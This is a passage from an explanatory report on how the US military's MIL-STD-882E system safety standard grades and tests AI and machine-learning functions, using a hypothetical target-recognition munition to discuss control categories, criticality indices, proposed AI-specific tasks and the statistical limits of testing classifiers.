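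STPA has other limits, which the guidebook acknowledges. Its results are qualitative, and their quality can vary widely with the analysts' skill. It also doesn't give each hazard a severity or probability, so it can't by itself show which functions are safety-critical. An evaluator could use STPA to find ways the example munition might hit the wrong truck, then grade the severity of each with the standard's table.

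### Does the harm have to be direct?

It is often easier to agree on how severe an accident is than on what "directly" means in the standard's definition. If the example munition's classifier labels a bus as a tank and the operator approves the attack, a strict reader could say that the classifier did not directly cause the deaths, because a person made the final decision. Under that reading, the classifier would not be a safety-critical function.

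The strict reading is reasonable because thorough software checks take time and money, and almost any program in an army could contribute to a death somehow. For example, a munition can end up in a storm because of a weather forecast. If evaluators put weather software, maps and radios on the same list as the fuze, they may have less time for the fuze. The standard has a second term, "safety-critical item", for hardware or software that could contribute to a severe hazard or that engineers add to reduce one. "Function" may therefore be meant for the direct causes and "item" for everything else.

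But other parts of the standard suggest that indirect causes also count. Its general definition of "safety-critical" omits the word "directly" and depends only on the severity of the consequence, and it gives safety-critical functions as an example. Under Task 208, analysts are to consider both the next effect in a possible mishap sequence and the final outcome, which would be unnecessary if only immediate causes mattered. The joint guidance also omits "directly" and defines safety-critical functions as those with a Catastrophic or Critical severity consequence.

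The rest of the definition is also hard to take literally, because it would exclude many functions that engineers would consider dangerous. It covers only functions whose failure "will" result in a mishap, but a classifier error kills nobody if the munition is out of range or the bus is empty.

The strongest reason to prefer the broad reading is that the standard accounts for directness later, when it grades how much control software has over a hazard. A classifier whose proposals need human approval can receive a lower control grade than one that starts attacks by itself. It would never receive that grade if it had already been left off the list for being indirect. The term "safety-critical item" doesn't solve the problem, because Task 208 assigns software grades to functions.

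A strict reading would also let contractors easily avoid the safety-critical label. They could add an approval button to the example munition and declare that its classifier no longer directly causes anything. Evaluators shouldn't assume before testing that the operator has enough time and information to catch an error, because that is one of the main things they need to find out.

The wording may change if the Department of Defense revises the standard or adopts a non-government one. Until then, a program can avoid arguments over the wording by stating in its safety plan that a function is critical if its failure could credibly lead to a severe mishap, even through other software or a person.

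### Hard cases

**Collision avoidance on an unarmed boat.** An uncrewed survey boat could sink a fishing boat and drown the crew, so its collision-avoidance program is safety-critical on the broad reading. The program might not qualify on the strict reading, because it only fails to prevent a collision that the boat's planned course causes. This would exclude many protective functions, which exist to prevent accidents with other causes. The mission reading could also exclude the program, since the boat can survey the seabed without it.

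Suppose route-planning software for army trucks chooses a bridge that can't carry their weight. A human driver may see the weight limit on a sign and stop. An uncrewed truck with no software for reading signs will drive onto the bridge, perhaps with people underneath. The planner is safety-critical for both trucks because it could cause a severe accident with either, but the uncrewed truck depends on it much more. A project that reuses a planner from a crewed vehicle should therefore repeat the safety analysis, even if it changes none of the code.

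An AI program that ranks buildings as possible targets is safety-critical on a broad reading of the term, even though it controls no weapon and an officer decides which buildings to attack. If the program labels a school as a headquarters and the officer accepts the label, the attack may kill children. An omission can be just as serious, such as failing to show that a building is on a no-strike list.

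The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 can apply to the list if the program uses supervised learning, but the Pentagon's autonomous systems guidebook excludes human decision aids that do not physically act. Evaluators can still use STPA from the guidebook, which describes the method as well suited to human-machine interactions and organisational influences. They would need to include the officer's workload and the pressure to approve targets quickly in their control structure diagram.

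A maintenance predictor estimates when a helicopter's gearbox will wear out. If mechanics inspect the gearbox every 50 flight hours anyway and use the program only to order spare parts early, a wrong prediction mostly costs money. If the army abolishes the inspections and relies on the program, a missed fault could bring down the helicopter. The same software is clearly safety-critical only in the second case. Classification is harder when inspections remain in the manual but mechanics hurry through them because the program has rated the gearbox healthy, so an analyst would have to look at what the mechanics actually do.

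A model that filters images for another model can be safety-critical even if it never identifies a target or moves the aircraft. To save computing power, the example munition might use a small model to discard images it labels as empty before they reach the classifier. Its developers may regard this model as a routine support function. But if it discards the images that show people walking up to a parked tank, the classifier will still correctly report a tank, and the operator, who sees only the images that passed the filter, could approve an attack without knowing about the people.

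The filter is therefore as critical as the classifier. Under the joint guidance, too, lower-level functions should take on the criticality of the larger function they serve. Manual 5000.101 also requires test planners to consider each model and the combined outcomes of all the models. For the example munition, they would have to start with the raw camera pictures, because a test set of pictures that had passed the filter would never contain the people it removed.

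## How much control the software has, and how much checking it must get

The example munition has two safety-critical AI functions, navigation and target recognition, and the worst mishap for each is Catastrophic. MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, requires engineers to grade how directly the software controls something dangerous and combine that grade with the severity of the mishap. The result determines how much analysis and testing the software must pass. For mechanical parts, engineers would instead estimate how probable the mishap is and read the risk from the matrix.

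### Why the standard does not rely on failure rates

Engineers can test 5,000 fuze springs, count the ones that break, and expect springs from the same factory to break about as often next year. Software does not wear out in this way. A program that mishandles 29 February will fail every 29 February and on no other day, however old it is. Engineers also write most weapon software for one type of weapon, so nobody has long records from similar programs. The standard explains that reliability figures for software "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware".

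Even a good reliability figure would not be enough, because reliable software is not necessarily safe. Green (2023) repeats this lesson from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a talk that gives his own views and not the Pentagon's. The example munition followed the wrong truck out of the smoke even though every component did what its specification required.

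The standard's reasoning applies less well to a learned classifier. Developers rarely know the error rate of ordinary software, but they always have one for a classifier because they test it on labelled images and count the mistakes. If it labels three out of a thousand test buses as tanks, an evaluator could enter 0.003 in the probability column, but that figure holds only for buses like those in the test images, so the standard's caution is still justified. Evaluators can measure a classifier's errors more easily than those of most software, but the code that the standard may require them to analyse reveals very little about how the classifier behaves.

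### Five categories of control

The standard grades each software function from 1 to 5. These grades are the software control categories, and a lower number means more control.

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention in time to prevent a mishap |
| 2 Semi-Autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent a mishap |
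| 3 Redundant Fault Tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
| 4 Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap |
| 5 No Safety Impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies or carries information that matters to safety |

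"Autonomous" means something different here than in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The directive classifies a whole weapon, while the standard grades one function at a time. Even when an operator approves every attack a munition makes, its navigation program may belong in category 1 if a steering error could send the munition into a friendly position before anyone could react.

The standard's term "control entity" also seems to allow a separate computer, rather than a person, to intervene. For the example munition, a simple program with a stored map could block any dive outside the area the commander had approved.

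Notes under the definitions also distinguish the categories by complexity. Category 1 includes complex software with "interacting parallel processors", whereas category 2 is for moderately complex software with no parallel processing or few interfaces. Most neural networks run on chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, so a literal reader could put nearly all of them in category 1. The notes probably refer to separate computers that interfere with one another, but a program seeking category 2 for its classifier should expect to be asked about parallel processing.

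### From the category to the required checks

A matrix combines the control category with the severity of the worst mishap to give the software criticality index. An index of 1 is the most critical.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-Autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
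| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No Safety Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a level of rigor, the set of analysis and test tasks that should give enough confidence that the function will perform as required. If a program does not specify or complete those tasks, it must record a fixed level of risk.

| Index | Required tasks | Risk level if the tasks are left undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; conduct in-depth safety-specific testing | High |
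| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; conduct in-depth safety-specific testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; conduct in-depth safety-specific testing | Medium |
| 4 | Conduct safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety | Not a safety risk |

Analysts check that the software's written requirements address every hazard. They examine the architecture to see how engineers divided the software and whether a fault in one part can spread to another. They also examine the code and the design, which describes how each part should work. Safety-specific tests target particular hazards. For the example munition, one test might send an abort command in the last second of a dive.

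The risk level for unfinished tasks is a default, so it doesn't depend on how often the software fails. A Catastrophic, category 1 classifier that nobody has examined counts as High risk whether it mislabels one bus in ten or one in ten million. The program manager must then decide, in writing, either to pay for the missing tasks or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the High risk. This is the right default because a contractor can't save money by skipping analysis and then report a lower risk for lack of evidence.

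Risk remains after engineers complete the tasks, so they use the results to reassess the original hazard. Guidance in the standard's appendix bases the risk level of any defect left in the software on the remaining protection. A defect that could cause a Catastrophic or Critical mishap is High risk if no independent safeguard could prevent it, and Serious risk if only one safeguard or human action could.

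### The same classifier in three weapons

Suppose the army puts the same trained classifier into three versions of the example munition. In all three, it makes the same mistakes, and the worst mishap it could cause is Catastrophic.

In the first version, nobody can recall the munition after launch. It searches an area, picks a target and dives. The classifier is in category 1 and has an index of 1, so the program must complete every task in the table, including code analysis.

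In the second version, an operator watches the video and can abort an attack in time. This puts the classifier in category 2, provided that the abort is independent of the classifier and the dive lasts long enough. If the operator needs six seconds to notice an error and send the command, an eight-second dive leaves enough time. If engineers later steepen the dive so that it takes four seconds, the classifier returns to category 1 even though nobody has changed it. When the mishap is Catastrophic, the index is 1 in both categories, so adding the abort doesn't remove any tasks. It would for a less severe mishap. If the software flew an unarmed $2 million drone over empty sea, where the worst outcome was a Critical loss of equipment, adding a reliable abort would change the index from 1 to 2 and end the requirement to analyse code.

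In the third version, the classifier only lists possible targets on a screen, and the operator chooses one and directs the munition to it. A contractor might call this category 4, because nothing will happen if the operator ignores the list. The index would then be 3, and the program could skip analyzing the design as well as the code.

That classification is doubtful. Category 4 (Influential) covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for mishaps of Marginal or Negligible severity. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper from the US Navy's weapons laboratories, concludes that category 3 is the safest category available for software that supplies safety-critical information about a Catastrophic hazard. A contractor could reply that, on this reading, the matrix's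 entry for Influential software with a Catastrophic mishap would never apply. Still, the definition of category 3 specifically mentions safety-critical information used for critical decisions, and a list of bombing targets fits that description very well.

Category 3 requires several redundant and independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. An operator with a second sensor, a current map of civilian traffic and a separate intelligence report might meet this requirement. An operator with only the classifier's list and the picture from the same camera would not, and the nearest remaining category is 2.

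| Version | Control category | Index | Analysis required, besides in-depth testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall after launch | 1 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| Operator can abort in time | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| Suggestions, with no independent check | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| Suggestions, with redundant independent checks | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design |
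| Suggestions, labelled "Influential" | 4 | 3 | Requirements, architecture |

A program can therefore reduce the checking its classifier must get by crediting the operator with a larger role. It normally assigns the control category long before any operator has used the weapon and shown whether that description is accurate.

The grade can also go out of date. The standard's guidance advises engineers to regrade old software when they connect it to other systems. If the army bought the classifier as a suggestion tool for a command post and later linked it directly to the munition's navigation program, the evidence gathered for category 3 would no longer be enough.

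### Why the tasks fit learned models badly

The tasks work best on software that people wrote line by line. If a requirement forbids the example munition from arming within 100 metres of its launcher, an analyst can trace it to a few lines of code that compare a distance with 100, and a tester can try 99 metres and 101. The requirement to recognise tanks has no equivalent lines. Engineers chose the structure of the network and the images, and a training program then adjusted perhaps millions of numbers until most of the answers were right, but no single number corresponds to buses.

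Reviewing the code is no more informative. Nagy and Sivapragasam report that, for an index of 1, joint guidance from the services calls for modified condition/decision coverage or an equivalent method. This coverage requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "dive when the operator has approved and has not aborted", three tests are enough: approval without an abort, no approval, and approval followed by an abort. The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition, with few such decisions. Testers could probably cover all of it with a handful of pictures without learning anything about how the classifier handles buses.

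Testers also cannot try every possible input. Nagy and Sivapragasam note that exhaustive testing is possible in theory for some learned models, but takes so long to compute that it is almost impossible even for small ones. A 10 by 10 pixel image, with each pixel black or white, has about 10³⁰ possible versions. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly 40 trillion years.

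Retraining a classifier can make it fail at things it used to get right. If engineers add 2,000 winter images to the training data so that the classifier copes with snow, the source code may stay the same while every learned number changes. The standard's tasks would still apply, because its definition of software includes the data that a computer needs to perform its functions. The definition also includes commercial and reused software, so it covers a network that the contractor downloaded and adapted. Somebody must therefore analyse the learned numbers as software, but the standard contains no method for doing so.

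For a classifier with an index of 1, this leaves the program three unattractive choices. It can leave the code analysis incomplete and record a High risk, review the ordinary code around the network and claim that this is sufficient, or redesign the weapon so that the index becomes 2, which doesn't require code analysis.

Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend the redesign. They argue that, without new methods of analysis, the most effective way to increase confidence is to make the AI less important to safety, and they set category 3 as the goal for any software with a Catastrophic hazard. The redesign is good engineering if the added safeguard is independent. A hand-written rule that blocks attacks on anything outside an approved area will work even if the classifier is badly wrong, but a second network trained on the same images may well share the first one's mistakes. Moving to an index of 2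 also removes the most obviously impossible task without making the remaining ones much more informative. They still include analysis of design, which for a neural network mainly means a description of its layers.

In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, Devoid and Middendorf argue that developers need a specialised safety process for AI components, in addition to the established processes for systems and software. Each of the three proposals below is an attempt at part of such a process.

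### The Navy's AI-specific tasks

Bruce Nagy, an engineer at the Navy's China Lake weapons centre, has developed the most detailed proposal, with funding from the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy's office for weapon safety. His proposal keeps the existing grading and changes the steps that follow. In the 2021 paper, he and his co-authors found no gap in how a functional hazard analysis identifies a dangerous function, because the severity, control category and index are the same whether or not the function uses AI.

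Engineers first decide whether a function counts as an "AI Type", which takes at least one point. A function gets one point if developers built it from approximations, such as simulated images, and another if they built it from a sample of a larger population. The example munition's classifier gets both if its training set mixes synthetic pictures with photographs of some of the world's tanks. An advantage of the test is that the result doesn't depend on what the contractor calls the software. But the test may also cover a good deal of ordinary engineering, since a table of lift and drag fitted to a sample of wind-tunnel measurements would seem to score as well.

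For each AI Type function, the developer must justify using AI and consider whether engineers could split the problem into smaller groups and handle each with conventional code. This might be possible if the weapon only has to find one model of missile launcher. The developer must also explain why the function needs its level of autonomy and whether a person or a conventional program could check it. Where no such check is possible, the developer documents the method's weaknesses, where the training data came from, and whether outsiders will review the data and the claimed success rate.

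The later questions concern bad inputs and training data. If the munition's camera sometimes sends half a picture, the developer must say whether the training set needs half pictures, whether it has enough of them, and whether artificially cropped ones resemble those the faulty camera produces. The developer also records whether the training data come from one source, several sources or a mixture, because the inputs in training should match those in use. A classifier trained on clean camera images might do poorly when the weapon feeds it combined camera and radar data.

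Nagy's *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (2022) turned this material into an "AI Development Plan" that a program office can require in a contract. The plan contains five types of document, including a justification report and a report on readiness for testing. The plan may be the most useful part of his work, because contractors tend to deliver the evidence the contract lists. The complete scheme has fourteen tasks across five stages (requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing), and the degree of confidence needed determines which tasks apply, according to Green.

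The team tried out its ideas on a fictional program in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one person. The robots follow satellite waypoints until they are close, then a neural network takes over and recognises the recipient from the side. Both must arrive at the same moment, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. The scenario closely resembles two missiles with one target. In 2021 the team had finished analysing the design and was still building the software. By the 2022 paper it had written code and a simulation that produced training data with 17 attributes and five classes.

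The exercise shows that engineers can answer the questions for a fairly realistic design, but it is weak evidence that the answers make weapons safer. The team derived its tasks from the fictional program, so that program isn't an independent test of them. Neither paper compares the errors found by engineers who used the tasks with those found by engineers who did not. Many of the questions also end in "Why or why not?", and there is no standard for an acceptable answer, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same justification for the example munition's autonomy passes.

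Nagy writes that adversarial machine learning, in which an enemy designs inputs to fool a model, is not considered a system safety issue, although he asks developers to analyse it where it is a concern. A safety analysis that follows this approach could leave out the case of a bus painted to look like a missile carrier, even though the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers enemy decoys.

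### Hazards in the training data

In the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert propose a hazard analysis that starts with machine-learning data sets instead of the software. The images largely determine what a classifier learns, so a missing type of image can be a hazard in the same way as a missing safety catch.

A hypothetical data set for the example munition shows why this could help. It has 40,000 images, of which 30 show buses and 30 show haystacks. A data scientist who only counted images would report two equally small gaps, but a safety analyst would consider what happens if the classifier mistakes each object for a target. Striking a haystack wastes a munition, while striking a bus may kill forty people, so the program should collect more bus images first.

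This gives safety engineers a task similar to their existing work, and they can do it before training begins, when changes are easy to make. Green expects preliminary hazard analysis to involve early work with the data set, and functional hazard analysis to help justify the cost of acquiring data. He also lists the safety workforce's lack of understanding of AI as an obstacle.

Data analysis has limits that better training for engineers would not remove. An analyst can notice that buses are rare in a data set only after thinking to look for them. Gaps are harder to find when they involve objects nobody thought to list or features nobody knew mattered, such as a shadow that appears in most pictures of tanks. Even if a data set has no visible gaps, the classifier may not have learned the right thing from it. Data analysis can therefore complement the method for learned models that the standard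 lacks, but cannot replace it.

### The Air Force's advice on complex functions

The Air Force has approached the problem through airworthiness, the process by which officials decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly. The USAF Airworthiness Office has issued advice on using "complex functions" for safety-critical tasks in aircraft. Learned navigation software seems to be a clear example. The office recommends that aircraft programs consult the Air Force's airworthiness specialists early in development about the architecture and design features the aircraft will need and how to tailor the criteria in MIL-HDBK-516C, the military handbook for airworthiness certification.

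Early consultation is valuable because conventional software can take over from learned software only if the wiring, computing power and sensors allow it, and engineers choose those in the first year or two. If the specialists first see the example munition after its only computer is full, they can recommend a backup controller, but the project will struggle to install it. Tailoring also lets officials replace a criterion that suits only hand-written code with one that learned software could meet or fail.

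This flexibility is also a weakness, because two programs could negotiate different criteria for similar neural networks. The recommendation to consult specialists does not specify what evidence they should accept. The approach also covers only flight, so airworthiness specialists might closely examine whether the example munition stays in the air without checking whether the object it dives at is a tank.

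### Where the revision of the standard stands

A new edition of MIL-STD-882E would be the obvious place for common rules. According to Green, the headquarters of the Air Force's Materiel Command drafted one, called 882F, in January 2021. In the cover letter, it admitted that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software and called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. It was also meant to include an AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, counterparts of the software tables above, but both were unfinished, and the level of rigor for AI still needed development.

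The Pentagon did not issue that draft. A month later it decided to set up a joint working group. Federal law requires agencies to use non-government standards where practical, so the group first had to find out whether a revision was the right course. It identified 31 candidates and found only one that seemed viable, GEIA-STD-0010 from the engineering society SAE International, which it rejected in December 2022, Hales reports. Among other faults, the SAE standard had no mandatory risk matrix and too little guidance on hazards that involve hardware, software and people. Officials overseeing military standards then told the group to ask standards bodies whether they could write a suitable standard, and to list the gaps in MIL-STD-882E.

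According to Green, possible additions by August 2023 included rigor tasks for AI, an enhanced functional hazard analysis and a plan for managing safety data. Change 1 followed in September and added no guidance on AI.

In October 2024 the choice between revising, replacing and cancelling the standard was still open, and the group had not yet sent its questions to the standards bodies. DeLuca and Vega expected the Air Force to make any revision in increments, with an 882G after 882F. They did not say which edition would deal with AI, so 882F might be published without covering it.

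MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 standard with its 2023 change, appears to remain in force. *System Safety Engineering*, an undated page from the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, USD(R&E), still presents it as the Pentagon's standard and lists the working group as updating it. Stronger evidence comes from *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, a Department of the Air Force safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, which refers to High risk under MIL-STD-882E. The supplement belongs to the same command that drafted 882F five years earlier, and that command would probably not cite the old edition if a new one had replaced it.

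MIL-STD-882E applies to AI because its definition of software covers learned models, but it has no tasks designed for them. A program office buying the example munition now would have to grade the classifier with the standard's 2012 tables and write any AI-specific tasks, such as Nagy's, into its own contract.

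## What test results can show about an AI function

MIL-STD-882E requires in-depth safety-specific testing of the example munition's classifier whether its software criticality index is 1, 2 or 3. A neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, so these tests provide most of the evidence on how often the classifier will mistake a bus for a tank, but simple arithmetic limits how much they can prove.

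### The zero-failure bound

Imagine that testers show the classifier n pictures of buses and it never labels one as a tank. If the true probability of a mistake on each picture is p, and the pictures are independent of one another, the classifier will get through all n without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

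p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. It is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

The safety standard's example ranges put Remote failures below 1 in 1,000 and Improbable failures below 1 in a million. A program would therefore need 2,995 failure-free trials to claim that a failure is Remote, and about 3 million to claim that it is Improbable. Ten live shots without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of one in four.

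If the classifier makes one mistake, testers need about 4,740 trials, rather than 2,995, to support an error limit of 1 in 1,000. They can't discard the mistake and start counting again, because with enough restarts even a bad classifier would eventually produce a clean run. A clean run obtained without restarting can also mislead, since a classifier with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 pictures without a mistake.

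### What the bound assumes

The formula treats the trials as independent, but frames from the same video are not. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames cover only 100 seconds. If those frames show 60 buses, the evidence is closer to 60 trials than to 3,000, and the upper limit is nearer 5% than 0.1%. Showing the model the same picture again adds no evidence, because a model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains.

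The trials must also resemble real use. Pai defines a model's failure probability by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong, so the figure depends on where the model is used as well as on the model itself. If testers photographed 2,995 German buses in summer, their result applies only to those conditions. An army that takes the munition to a country with differently shaped buses can't assume that the 1 in 1,000 limit still holds, even with the same software.

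Finally, the count applies to one unchanged model, so it restarts at zero whenever engineers retrain the classifier, even on the same pictures. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 warns that repeated training on the same inputs may produce different models.

Conventional weapons can break these assumptions too. Fuze springs from one batch of steel are not fully independent, and a fuze tested only in mild weather may fail in the Arctic. But engineers usually know from physics how cold affects steel, so they can judge how well a test result will apply in other conditions. They have no comparable theory to predict which images will cause a neural network to make errors.

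### Why tests cannot show very low failure rates

The best-known argument about the limits of testing, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concerns ordinary software in systems such as flight controls, for which designers have traditionally demanded a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per mission. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

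Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the required testing time enough. Some engineers plot how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the curve to predict its future reliability. When Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experimental program, the curve implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

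Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot establish independence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for a century, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. An evaluator should also be suspicious of a contractor who multiplies the error rates of two neural networks to estimate how often both will fail, especially if both were trained on the same images.

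Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. Testers can show very low failure rates for these systems in a reasonable time. In their example, the system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, so testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. A computer could also test the classifier quickly, getting through 3 million stored pictures in about 83 hours at ten a second, but testers would first have to collect 3 million independent, realistic pictures and label each one correctly. At ten seconds a label, the labelling alone would take one person about four years.

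Ashmore (2014), writing at the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that a reliability figure matters for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test of acceptable risk. Ashmore shows that engineers can obtain such a figure in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards therefore tend not to require one, so a program that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is a good reason to measure the classifier's errors even though MIL-STD-882E grades software without failure rates.

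Evaluators can also use evidence other than trials. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to establish whether a design has a stated property. They could help prove that the munition's software never commands a dive outside an approved area, because engineers can define the area with coordinates. There is no equivalent proof that the classifier never mistakes a bus for a tank, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a bus.

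For the example munition, the classic argument rules out only claims of extremely low error rates. A well-funded test program could show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 per attack, and perhaps below 1 in 10,000. Whether either limit is good enough depends partly on how many munitions the army fires. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an army that fires 20,000 munitions should expect two such errors.

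### Accuracy and false alarms

Even an exact error rate can make an AI function seem safer than it is. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of military vehicles and mistakes only 0.1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. If it searches an area with 10 military and 10,000 civilian vehicles, it will flag about 10 of each on average, so about half of the vehicles it flags will be civilian.

| | Labelled military | Labelled civilian |
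|---|---|---|
| 10 military vehicles | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 civilian vehicles | 10 | 9,990 |

On average, the classifier correctly labels 9.9 vehicles as military and mislabels 10 civilian vehicles as military. A munition that attacked every vehicle with that label would therefore hit slightly more civilian vehicles than military ones.

Testers describe such results with three measures. Recall is the share of military vehicles that the classifier finds, here 99%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, here just under 50%. Accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right, here 99.9%. A program that labelled every vehicle civilian would be right 10,000 times out of 10,010, which is slightly more accurate than the classifier. The Department of Defense's AI testing guidebook makes the same point with the example of a program that would be 99.99999% accurate but useless because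 it always predicts that terrorists will not attack.

Manual 5000.101 requires test strategies to include model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, but precision depends on the mix of military and civilian vehicles. On a test set with 1,000 of each, the same classifier would raise 990 true alarms and one false alarm, for a precision of 99.9%. A contractor could report that figure honestly and still mislead commanders about how the classifier would perform in traffic. Evaluators should ask for the false-alarm rate itself and recalculate precision for the places where the army expects to fight.

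To expect one false alarm instead of ten among the 10,000 civilian vehicles, the army needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, and testers need about 30,000 trials without a false alarm to show it. Raising the confidence threshold to reduce false alarms would also mean more missed targets, as with the air-defence classifier. The guidebook advises testers to check that the balance between the two errors reflects what users care about. It cautions that F1, a popular combined score, treats precision and recall as equally important, which is rarely true of a real mission.

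### From a safety target to a model requirement

A weapon or vehicle usually takes many pictures of an object before it acts, so the error rate per picture is not the error rate of the whole system. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes a way to derive one from the other, using the example of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs and warns pilots who are approaching a restricted area.

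The derivation starts from the harm a failed warning would cause. Pilots already watch for the signs, so such a failure is minor, and the aircraft is allowed one per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts using a fault tree, a diagram of how failures in the parts combine into a failure of the whole. After adjusting for the number of signs on an average flight, Pai allows the sign detector to miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

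The aircraft's speed, its brakes and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 pictures of each sign. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses 7 or more. If q is the probability of a miss in each picture, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = Σ C(12, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to k = 12,

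where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from 12. This sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the sum then falls to about 1 in 20,000. A network that overlooks the sign in one picture out of ten could therefore be good enough.

Developers also need to know how many pictures it takes to measure q. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to differ from the true value. By this inequality, developers need 26,393 independent pictures to keep the chance of an error larger than 0.012 below 1 in 1,000. Pai notes that this figure is pessimistic and that other statistical methods might need fewer.

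The assumption of independence is again weak, because fog that hides the sign in one picture probably hides it in the next. Pai accepts that pictures from a moving camera are not independent. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in either all 12 pictures or none, so a miss rate of 0.1 per picture makes the system overlook one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate.

Pai replies that the assumption only helps to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the system with real sequences of pictures. The reply is fair, but the zero-failure bound applies again to that verification. To show directly that the system misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000, testers need about 15,000 approaches without a miss. Pai's method gives developers a sensible target for the network, but testers must still run those approaches.

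The paper is a derivation and reports no tests of a real detector. It also leaves out false alarms by assuming that nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. For the example munition, false alarms are the main danger. If engineers applied the six-of-twelve rule to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per picture and assumed that errors in different pictures are independent, they would calculate that the munition would mistake a civilian vehicle for a target about once in 10¹⁵ encounters. But a bus that looks like a tank in one picture will probably look like one in the next, so the rule might not remove any of the ten false alarms.

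### The four datasets

The four datasets in Manual 5000.101 differ in their purpose and in who may see them.

| Dataset | What it is for | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model; nobody may use it to judge operational performance | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checking progress and choosing settings, such as the number of layers | Developers, with access for testers |
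| Test | Measuring the finished model in the same way on both sides | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measuring how the model handles operational conditions and unfamiliar inputs | Testers only |

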